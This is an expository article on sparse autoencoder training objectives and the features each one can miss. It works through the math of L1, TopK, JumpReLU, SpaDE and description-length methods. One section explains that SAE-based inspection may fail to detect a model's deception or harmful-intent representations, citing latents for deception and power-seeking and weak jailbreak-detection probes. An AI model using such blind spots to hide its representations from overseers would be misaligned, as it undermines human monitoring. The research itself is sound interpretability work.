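# Training objectives for sparse autoencoders and the blind spots they leave

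## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do and what it can miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts each snapshot of that activity into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the snapshot from the nonzero ones. Ideally each position in the list, called a unit, stands for something a person can name. Early SAEs on a small language model had units for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

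Training adjusts an SAE to lower a single number, the loss, without using a list of concepts to find. The training objective is this loss together with any rule that limits how many units may be active. Anything that has little effect on the loss can be missing from the trained SAE, even if it matters a great deal to the person interpreting the SAE.

### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many SAE experiments, each activation has 768 entries. A single entry usually responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to learn much by reading the entries one by one. The common working assumption is that each feature, a property that the network itself represents, corresponds to a direction in the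 space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly keeps track of far more properties than that. Superposition is the name for what happens when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Take one dimension and two features, each either on (1) or off (0), and store them as

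x = f₁ − f₂

x is 1 if only the first feature is on and −1 if only the second is on. ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, can read them back: ReLU(x) gives the first feature and ReLU(−x) gives the second. This fails only when both features are on, because x is then 0, the same as when neither is on. If each feature is on in one input out of a hundred, independently of the other, the failure occurs once in ten thousand inputs. Sharing a dimension therefore causes few errors as long as the features are sparse, that is, rarely on. A purely linear readout does much worse, and never accounts for more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the two are.

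SAEs apply the same idea in reverse. If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a list longer than the number of dimensions, then searching for directions that can reconstruct each activation from a few terms might recover that list.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Most SAEs share one form, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write out in full. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

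z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction in activation space. These directions form the dictionary, and the number of them is the SAE's width. For example, *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) used 4,096 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Whether any given latent in the SAE matches a feature of the network under study is an open question.

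The general loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z) + αA

The first term of the training loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a measure S of how far the code is from sparse, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Without some pressure toward sparsity, an SAE wider than the activation could copy its input and leave nothing to interpret. The third term is optional, and is usually added to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

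The Standard SAE uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, for which S is the sum of the latent activations. This sum is a substitute for the number of active latents, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly because it changes in whole-number jumps and has no slope to follow. Training also has to hold the decoder directions at length one. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every latent activation and doubling every direction, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

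The substitute has a price, which a single latent is enough to show. Suppose a feature is present with true size a, and the latent reports z. The loss is

(a − z)² + λz

For a feature of size a and a latent activation z ≥ 0, the loss (a − z)² + λz has slope −2(a − z) + λ with respect to z, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. Every active latent is therefore too small by λ/2, and if a is below λ/2, the best value of z is zero. This shrinkage removes a larger share of weaker features. With λ = 1, a feature of size 1 is reconstructed as ½, which is the example Rajamanoharan and colleagues use. With λ = 0.2, features of size 1, 0.3 and 0.08 are reconstructed as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.

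This effect is known as shrinkage. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) measured it on a toy network by freezing an SAE's choice of active latents and refitting only their sizes. For the SAE with an L1 penalty, the sizes rose by 22.5% on average and the reconstruction error fell by 91.2%. These figures come from one small network and one value of λ, but the algebra predicts the direction of the error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the penalty also leaves the latent directions worse than they could be, which refitting the sizes cannot fix.

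### Sparsity without a penalty on size

Later objectives are designed to keep the code sparse without shrinking the latents that stay active. TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to large language models, keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. The researcher picks the number of active latents directly, and the loss needs no sparsity term. In Bal's refitting test, the latent sizes in a TopK code changed by only −0.05%.

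A fixed k gives a simple input as many latents as a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this by keeping the k × B largest latent activations across a batch of B inputs, so that k becomes the average number per input. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, so an input's code no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch.

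The Matryoshka SAE, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), is trained to reconstruct each activation from the first m₁ latents alone, then from the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the errors from these reconstructions. Because the early latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, training favours common, general concepts at the front of the dictionary.

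Other training methods learn a separate threshold for each latent (JumpReLU) or minimize the number of bits needed to transmit the code (description length). None of these methods has a loss term for whether a latent matches a feature, because nobody has a list of a language model's features to compare the latents with.

### How researchers score an SAE

Two numbers appear in almost every SAE paper. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

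1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total variance of x)

The fraction of variance explained equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The two should be read together, because an SAE can reconstruct more when more latents are active. Even good values on both are little evidence that the SAE has found interpretable structure. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input. It could assign a latent to every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly, but it would be a lookup table with no structure to interpret.

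An SAE can also use fewer latents than it has. Some latents are dead, meaning that they never activate over a long stretch of data, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. In their experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation that the live latents miss.

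To find out whether a property is readable, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that learns the property from labelled examples. A probe on the raw activations tests whether the network represents the property in an accessible form, and a probe on the SAE's code tests whether the property has survived the encoding. Gao and colleagues ran a stricter version on 61 yes-or-no tasks, allowing the probe only the single best latent for each task. Probes are often scored by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

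### Four kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a feature or input change that matters for some task but that the SAE's code misses, distorts or only weakly reflects. It helps to distinguish four kinds, because a test that detects one can easily miss another.

**An SAE can leave a feature with no latent to represent it.** In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) imagines an SAE with three latents and a network with three features, two of them common and often present together. If each common feature has its own latent, an input with both features activates two latents, and the L1 penalty counts both. Representing the pair with one latent lowers the penalty, for example from 2 to about 1.41 when both features have size 1 and are at right angles. If the third feature is rare enough, the loss is lowest when two latents represent the common features separately, the third represents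 the pair, and none represents the rare feature. SAEs also miss many features in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained four types of SAE on activations built from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

**A feature whose latent is mixed with others or fails to fire.** The pair latent in Till's example is a mixture, and a researcher looking at the inputs that activate it might well give it a plausible name. A latent that fails to fire is harder to spot. In a well-trained TopK SAE, Bal found latents that lay almost exactly along a feature's line (a cosine similarity of 0.9997, where 1 is perfect) but stayed at zero in all 500 test inputs that contained the feature. The network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line, as in x = f₁ −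 f₂. The SAE had learned one latent for the line, and since a latent can't be negative, it fired for one feature and never for the other. A comparison of directions that ignores the sign counts both features as recovered.

A change in the input may hardly change the SAE's code. Balogh reserves the term "blind spot" for this case and gives the example of a clinical system that has to distinguish "the patient received 3 doses" from "the patient received 8 doses". The network's activations may differ clearly between the two sentences while the SAE's codes are nearly the same. For a digit the damage is limited, since any later step can read the number from the text. Negation, the severity of a condition or the side of the body is often not expressed by a single word, so a weak response in the code could do more harm in those cases.

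An SAE can have a high explained variance and still miss most directions in the activations. Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so if one direction carries nine tenths of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs only that direction scores 0.9. The latents can also be wrong when the reconstruction is exact. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a TopK SAE can reconstruct a dominant direction exactly, either with one latent that points along it or with several that point partly elsewhere and whose components in other directions cancel out.

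An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot show what the activation does not contain. When both features in x = f₁ − f₂ are on, x is zero, and no SAE could distinguish that input from one where both are off. Bal's toy network had to fit 32 features into 8 dimensions, and it dropped the 10 least important entirely. A probe on the raw activations can help show whether the network or the SAE lost a concept. In a study of chess-playing networks that Shi and colleagues review, linear probes did poorly on 6 of 15 strategy concepts, and the SAEs did worst on those concepts, which suggests that the networks represented them weakly. However, a poor result from a linear probe does not prove that the concept is absent, as the cap of one half in the two-feature example shows.

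### Why blind spots matter for inspecting models

How much a blind spot matters depends on what the SAE is for. Someone who wants to detect a concept they can already name can instead train a classifier directly on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers on SAE codes did no better than classifiers on the activations, and they attribute this to information lost in reconstruction. They argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody has specified in advance, for example when an auditor looks for unknown biases in a model.

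A blind spot is also hardest to notice in that use, because an auditor who does not know what to look for has no labelled examples for training a probe to check the SAE against. Researchers at Anthropic found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared to respond to deception, power-seeking and vulnerable code, and forcing selected latents on changed the outputs in the expected way. Shi and colleagues note that these were hand-picked successes, with no measurement of how reliably the latents detect anything, and that the researchers expected their SAEs to fall orders of magnitude short of the model's full set of features. If a latent labelled "deception" does not activate, the model may not be representing deception on that input, or it may be representing a form of deception that the training objective did not reward the SAE for keeping.

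## JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each latent

In a Standard SAE, the L1 penalty that keeps the code sparse also shrinks the latents that stay active. JumpReLU separates the question of whether a latent is active from the question of how large it is. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave every latent its own threshold θ, a positive number that training adjusts. Let z now stand for a latent's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before the activation function, and let f stand for the finished code. Then

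JumpReLU(z) = z · H(z − θ)

H is the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents. Each active latent costs λ whatever its size, so the penalty gives no reason to make it smaller.

### Which values survive, and at what size

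Suppose an activation contains three features of sizes 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the SAE has five latents. Three match the features exactly. The other two represent absent features, but one has a pre-activation of 0.15 because its direction overlaps with the others. An L1 weight of 0.4 lowers every active latent by 0.2, half the weight, which gives the same cutoff as a JumpReLU threshold of 0.2.

| True size | Pre-activation | ReLU alone | ReLU with L1 shrinkage | JumpReLU, θ = 0.2 |
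|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU alone leaves a false positive. Adding the L1 penalty removes it, but also lowers each real feature's activation by 0.2, which reduces the weakest to a fifth of its value. JumpReLU removes the false positive and leaves the real features' activations unchanged.

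A threshold of 0.2 would also remove a real feature of size 0.15. If a latent reconstructs a feature of size a perfectly, switching it off raises the reconstruction error by a² and lowers the sparsity penalty by λ, so the total loss is the same either way when a = √λ. A threshold of 0.2 therefore corresponds to an L0 weight λ of 0.04. Dropping the feature of size 0.15 adds 0.0225 to the loss, which is less than the 0.04 penalty for keeping it. JumpReLU removes shrinkage, but it can still miss a feature that is always weak, however much the network relies on it.

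### Training a threshold that has no slope

Gradient descent updates each parameter using the slope of the loss, but for any single activation the loss has no useful slope with respect to the threshold θ. Raising θ from 0.2 to 0.2001 changes nothing unless the pre-activation lies between those two values, in which case the loss jumps.

The average loss over many activations is smooth, however. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off for a small share of activations, and that share depends on p(θ), the density of pre-activations at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope of the average loss:

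(average of I where z = θ, minus λ) × p(θ), with I = 2θ d · (x − x̂)

Here d is the latent's direction, I is the increase in reconstruction error when the latent switches off, and λ is the accompanying decrease in the sparsity penalty. The threshold stops moving when I equals λ on average. For the perfectly reconstructed feature above, the average of I is θ², so θ = √λ again.

To estimate this slope from a batch of data, they used a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its code and its loss with the true step function. When training then works backwards to find the gradients, it replaces the missing derivatives with respect to θ by invented ones, called pseudo-derivatives:

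for H(z − θ): −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

for JumpReLU(z): −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

K is a kernel, a function that picks out pre-activations close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a rectangular function, which equals 1 for inputs between −½ and ½, and 0 elsewhere, so the bandwidth ε is the width of the window around θ.

With λ = 0.04, ε = 0.001 and a threshold θ of 0.1, only activations with z between 0.0995 and 0.1005 affect the threshold, and each contributes (I − λ)/ε to the slope. Since I averages 0.1² = 0.01 in that window, the average contribution is (0.01 − 0.04)/0.001 = −30, which is negative, so gradient descent raises the threshold. At θ = 0.3 the average contribution is +50 and the threshold falls, while at θ = 0.2 the average contribution is zero.

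Averaging these contributions over a batch amounts to kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate how densely data lie around a point by counting what falls in a window. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that a wide window gives stable but biased estimates, and the resulting SAEs are sparse but reconstruct less well than they could. If the window is too narrow, the estimates are too noisy to train the thresholds, and the code never becomes sparse. A bandwidth (window width) of 0.001 worked across layers once the activations were scaled to a mean squared length of one. The shape of the kernel made little difference.

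The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder matrices get no gradient from it and are trained only to reconstruct, much as in a TopK SAE. One could define pseudo-derivatives for those matrices too, but a developer of the method wrote in the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs* that this worked less well than applying the penalty to the thresholds alone.

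The recipe can be hard to use in practice. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 LessWrong post, describes runs in which L0 barely fell, and raising the penalty seemed to have no effect, until about a billion tokens into training. Its author never got the original recipe to work on a toy model. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible because a threshold moves only when a pre-activation lands within 0.0005 of it. The author still expects JumpReLU to be better than BatchTopK in principle, since BatchTopK applies one threshold to the whole SAE and some latents may need a higher one than others.

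### The 2024 comparison

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK and with Gated SAEs, an earlier design of theirs. Gated SAEs determine which latents are active separately from how large they are, but are trained with an L1 penalty. The team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. To measure fidelity, they replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

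At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently reconstructed activations better than Gated and at least as well as TopK, often slightly better. "Jumping Ahead" describes this as a mild improvement, which seems right. JumpReLU also took less compute to train, since it needs no sorting and no auxiliary loss.

JumpReLU's latents were about as interpretable as those of the other two methods. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs and gave all three designs similar ratings. In an automated test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then predicted its activations from that explanation. The three designs differed only slightly. All did much better than a randomly initialized SAE, though even the random one scored clearly above zero.

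JumpReLU and TopK did have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but a much larger share of the latents active on an average token. A dictionary of 131,000 latents could contain up to 78 of them, and an SAE with that many would have at least seven active on an average token, out of fewer than 100 active latents in total.

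This barely affects an average over randomly chosen latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed this out in a 2025 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and tried weighting each latent's interpretability score by how often it fires.

### Gemma Scope and the suites that followed

Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, which researchers can download instead of training their own. The release covers every layer of the 2B and 9B versions and has over 30 million latents in total. They kept the loss from *Jumping Ahead* unchanged. The project took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, so few academic groups could repeat it with a different objective.

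McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the suite to Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and changed the loss. In place of λ‖f‖₀ they used a quadratic penalty around a target L*:

λ(2/L*)(‖f‖₀ − L*)²

With the original penalty, a researcher has to find by trial and error which λ gives the desired L0. Here the target is explicit. For a target of 100, the cost of one more active latent is about zero at 100, λ at 125 and 4λ at 200, and below 100 an extra latent lowers the penalty. (McDougall and colleagues describe the force at twice the target as roughly that of the original penalty, but their formula makes it four times as strong.)

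If training applies the square to each input separately, as the formula suggests, the penalty also increases when the count varies between inputs. That would push simple and complicated inputs toward using the same number of latents and weaken one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK. Averaging the count over a batch before squaring would avoid this.

McDougall and colleagues also added a penalty on latents that fire too often. An aggressive version eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the released models use the quadratic and frequency penalties, along with a version of the Matryoshka loss. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page recommends SAEs with a target L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

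Whether removing the frequent latents is an improvement depends on what they represent. A 2025 workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. The individual latents changed with the random seed used for training, but the subspace they span stayed the same. This suggests that they reflect something real in the network, perhaps a quantity that is nearly always present and can be positive or negative. An SAE with non-negative latents needs two latents to represent such a quantity. Under a frequency penalty, the quantity is still in the activations, so the SAE has to reconstruct it from rarer latents or leave it out. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raised a related concern in 2024, that suppressing frequent latents might eliminate JumpReLU's lead in fidelity over Gated SAEs.

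Developers were still choosing JumpReLU for new suites in 2026. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models with the same bandwidth of 0.001 and target L0 values of 80 and 160. They chose JumpReLU, citing its slight advantage in earlier work and Gemma Scope's strong performance. Doubling L0 had little effect on the variance explained but generally brought the model's predictions closer to the original ones.

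Popularity is weak evidence that the objective captures what people need. Smith and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs on detecting harmful intent in user prompts. The hard test used new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect. A probe on a single latent could not fit its training data, and probes on about 20 latents fitted it but did distinctly worse on the hard test. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe on the reconstructed activations was also worse than one on the originals, which suggests that the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information. The team that had developed JumpReLU made fundamental SAE research a lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere.

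### Noise and the number of active latents

A TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents in advance. In a JumpReLU SAE, that number depends on the learned thresholds and on how the pre-activations are distributed around them, so it can change if the distribution does.

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) added random noise to the pre-activations before the threshold, in SAEs with 2,048 latents trained on a one-layer language model. They used a quadratic penalty with a target L0 of 256. Without noise, L0 settled at about 270, and it stayed around there with the least noise. As the noise increased, L0 rose to 331, then fell to 203, and then to 122 at the strongest setting. Baker and Li attribute the low values to noise pushing pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds.

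Under the same noise, TopK still selected the right number of latents, but two passes over the same token selected very different ones. The share of latents selected in either pass that were selected in both was between 0.08 and 0.29, compared with 0.07 expected by chance. For the JumpReLU SAEs that stayed near their target, this share was about 0.7.

Ordinary SAEs have no such noise, and these results come from one layer of one small model, so the exact figures matter less than the mechanism. Anyone comparing objectives should report the L0 each SAE reached, because a JumpReLU SAE that misses its target L0 may reconstruct better or worse for that reason alone.

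### The shape of what a latent can pick out

A learned threshold sets how strongly a feature must be present before its latent fires. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that the shape of the region where a latent is active is a more basic limit, and a threshold can't change that shape.

Activation functions can be described as projections, where each one replaces the pre-activations with the nearest point in some allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, it contains only those with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a shifted step function, each of which is a projection. The allowed set limits which activations can switch a latent on.

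A ReLU latent with encoder direction w and offset c is active when w · x + c > 0. The inputs that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent is active when w · x + c > θ, which moves the boundary but still gives a half-space. Either kind of latent can therefore be active for one concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others (linear separability).

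A TopK latent is active only when it is among the k largest, so the region of inputs where it is active depends on the other latents and can have a more complicated shape. TopK can therefore separate concepts as long as they differ in angle. But because k is fixed, it uses the same number of latents for every concept, even though some concepts vary along a single direction and others along many. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for concepts that vary along more directions.

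Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial data. For separability, they placed six clusters of points in a plane, at equal angles around the centre and alternating between 1 and 3 units from it. The three outer clusters form a triangle that contains the inner ones, so any half-plane that covers an inner cluster also covers at least one outer cluster. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 when the latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster.

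One experiment tested concepts of different complexity using five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents and reached 80% for nearly all clusters across its settings.

Their proposed alternative, SpaDE, gives each latent a prototype, a point Wᵢ in the space of activations, and uses distance instead of direction:

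f = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − Wᵢ‖², over all prototypes i)

Sparsemax finds the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is nearest to its input, often setting many of them to exactly zero. If λ, which here is a learned scale and not the sparsity weight, is 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.5, the code is 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the squared distances are 0.1, 1.5 and 2, only the latent with the nearest prototype is active. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, and adapted to the clusters of different dimension.

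SpaDE's advantage also held on activations from two kinds of trained network. In small transformers that had learned an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had the most selective latents for all ten image classes, with a perfect F1 for four.

Too little training may explain part of JumpReLU's low scores. The SAEs for the six clusters trained on about 4 million points, and the LessWrong post suggests that thresholds can take far longer to settle. Longer training would not remove the half-space limit, but that limit applies only to single latents. Several half-spaces together can pick out a cluster that none of them isolates alone. Combining latents helped little in the toy test, because the full ReLU and JumpReLU codes for three of the six clusters were so similar that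 a clustering algorithm put them in one group.

A larger doubt about SpaDE is that Hindupur and colleagues tested only concepts that exclude one another, such as a noun and a verb, but a language model's activation usually contains many features at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that when latents stand for points instead of directions, the reconstruction is a weighted average of those points and can't lie outside the region they enclose. Suppose two features have directions d₁ and d₂, and the SAE has one point at each. When both features are fully present, the activation is d₁ + d₂, which is not a weighted average of d₁ and d₂. The SAE then needs another latent for the combination, much like the merged latent in Till's example, whereas a JumpReLU SAE can activate the two features' latents together.

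## Description length: choosing the code that takes fewest bits

JumpReLU's penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whether the dictionary has a thousand latents or a million. Extra width doesn't increase the penalty, so if a wider SAE can reconstruct activations equally well with fewer active latents, its loss goes down. At the extreme, this leads to the lookup table that Gao and colleagues described, with one latent for every activation. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed counting bits instead of active latents. Picking out one latent among a million takes more bits than picking out one among a thousand, so this measure also penalizes width. They call an SAE chosen this way an MDL-SAE, after minimal description length, the principle that the best model of data is the one that gives the shortest description of it.

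### The message and its cost

Imagine a sender who wants to transmit a network's activations to a receiver, with a fixed tolerance for error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation, its code. The receiver runs each code through the decoder to get an approximate activation. With enough activations, the cost of the decoder per activation becomes negligible, and Ayonrinde and colleagues drop it. What remains is the description length (DL) of the code:

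DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here D is the width and B is the number of bits used to encode the value of one active latent. Identifying one latent among D takes log₂ D bits. The formula is an upper bound because common latents could have shorter codes than rare ones. If the sender and receiver know how often each latent takes each value, the average number of bits needed for a latent falls to its entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values.

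Ayonrinde and colleagues work through an example with an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They set B, the number of bits for each active latent's value, to 7 instead of 8 because latents are never negative and need no sign bit. Identifying each active latent takes log₂ 25,000, or about 14.6 bits, so the code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw entries at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. Raw entries can be negative, so adding a sign bit would bring this to 6,144. The comparison favors the SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because its reconstructions explain only 93% of the variance.

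The formula also shows how much L0 must fall to justify a wider autoencoder. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so going from 25,000 latents to 50,000 shortens this code only if L0 falls from 65 to about 62. If L0 were the only criterion, any drop would count as an improvement.

The hypothetical lookup table has one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Identifying one latent takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and recording its size takes another 7, for a total of 2,006. The forum version of the work gives 13,993 because it multiplies 1,999 by 7 instead of adding them. When a reader asked about this, Ayonrinde confirmed the multiplication and pointed out that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE's 1,405. At 2,006 bits, the lookup table still needs more than the SAE, but 1.4 times as many bits rather than 10 times.

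Even that margin depends on counting every possible sequence. A lookup table for a data set of a billion activations needs only about 30 bits to name a latent, far fewer than 1,405. But its decoder needs a separate 768-entry direction for each activation. At 7 bits per entry, that is 5,376 bits, as many as it takes to send the activation itself. The ordinary SAE's decoder takes about 134 million bits in total, or 0.13 bits per activation when spread over the same data. Leaving out the decoder is therefore safe for the ordinary SAE, but it can make a comparison wrong at extreme widths like the lookup table's, where the decoder takes most of the bits.

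### Reading one latent at a time

A short code can still be hard to interpret. A powerful nonlinear autoencoder could probably compress activations further than an SAE can, but the meaning of each number in its code might depend on all the others. Interpreting 25,000 such latents could mean considering over 312 million pairs, plus larger groups.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, which says that the explanation of a whole code must be the sum of the explanations of its latents. For example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball. An SAE's decoder meets this requirement because a latent contributes the same direction whatever else is active, so a researcher can change one latent and predict the effect on the reconstruction without looking at the rest.

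If people are to read latents separately, the code's length should be counted as the sum of the latents' separate entropies, even when patterns linking the latents would allow a shorter code.

### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Description length here is a rule for choosing among trained SAEs. Researchers first fix a tolerance, either for the reconstruction error or for how much worse the network predicts when the reconstruction replaces its activation. They then train SAEs of various widths and L0 values that stay within that tolerance. For each SAE, they round the latent activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows and add up the entropies of the rounded latents. They pick the SAE with the smallest total.

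Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs to a mean squared error of 0.0150, which usually took more than a thousand passes through the data. About 5 bits per nonzero latent were enough, and rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001.

Among SAEs with equal error, narrow ones with many active latents had long codes, mostly because many activation sizes had to be sent. Their latents were small fragments of digits or, at the extreme, dense patterns spread over the image. Very wide SAEs with few active latents also had long codes, because identifying each active latent took many bits. Their latents looked like whole digits from the training set. SAEs between these two groups had the shortest codes, with latents for longer strokes that several digits could share.

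Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, and it is encouraging that the rule found them without labels. But the result is small, because the SAEs worked on images rather than a network's activations, and nobody measured whether people understood the strokes better than the alternatives. The widest SAEs also began to overfit, so training had to stop early, which made their latents noisier and may have exaggerated the contrast.

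### When splitting a feature saves bits

Wider SAEs often split a feature from a narrower SAE into several. Sometimes this is useful, as when separate latents for quantifiers and category theory replace a single latent for mathematical terminology. In another case that Ayonrinde and colleagues cite, an SAE had dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Splits like these can lower an SAE's L0 without the SAE learning any new direction.

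Their toy example has two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One SAE has a latent for A and a latent for B, and activates both when both features are present. The other has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and A and B together, so it never needs more than one. Both reconstruct every input perfectly. Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs:

| | Latents | L0 | Bits per input |
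|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (together on 1%) | two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| | three | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| A and B together on 8% | two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| | three | 0.12 | 0.685 |

Each latent in the two-latent code fires with probability 0.1 and has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the code takes 0.938 bits. If the features are independent, the latents in the three-latent code fire with probabilities 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and the code takes 0.436 + 0.436 + 0.081 = 0.953 bits. The three-latent code has the lower L0 whether the features are independent or often occur together. For features this common, however, it is shorter only when A and B occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of roughly 0.16.

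Both codes carry the same information, so the difference in bits comes entirely from encoding each latent separately. When A and B are independent, the two-latent code wastes no bits. Adding a third latent for the combination creates a dependence, because the latent for A alone is never active together with the latent for B alone, and encoding them separately wastes bits. When A and B nearly always coincide, the two-latent code wastes bits by encoding the same event twice. Among codes with the same information, the shortest is therefore the one whose latents are closest to statistically independent. Minimizing L0 doesn't favor independent latents. Giving the combination its own latent, separate from those for A alone and B alone, lowers L0 whenever the combination occurs at all, so a low L0 is weak evidence that the latents match features the network represents separately.

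Independent latents don't always match meaningful features. If two features are "French" and "legal text" and the training data contain many French contracts, the shortest code has a latent for French legal text and none that fires on all French.

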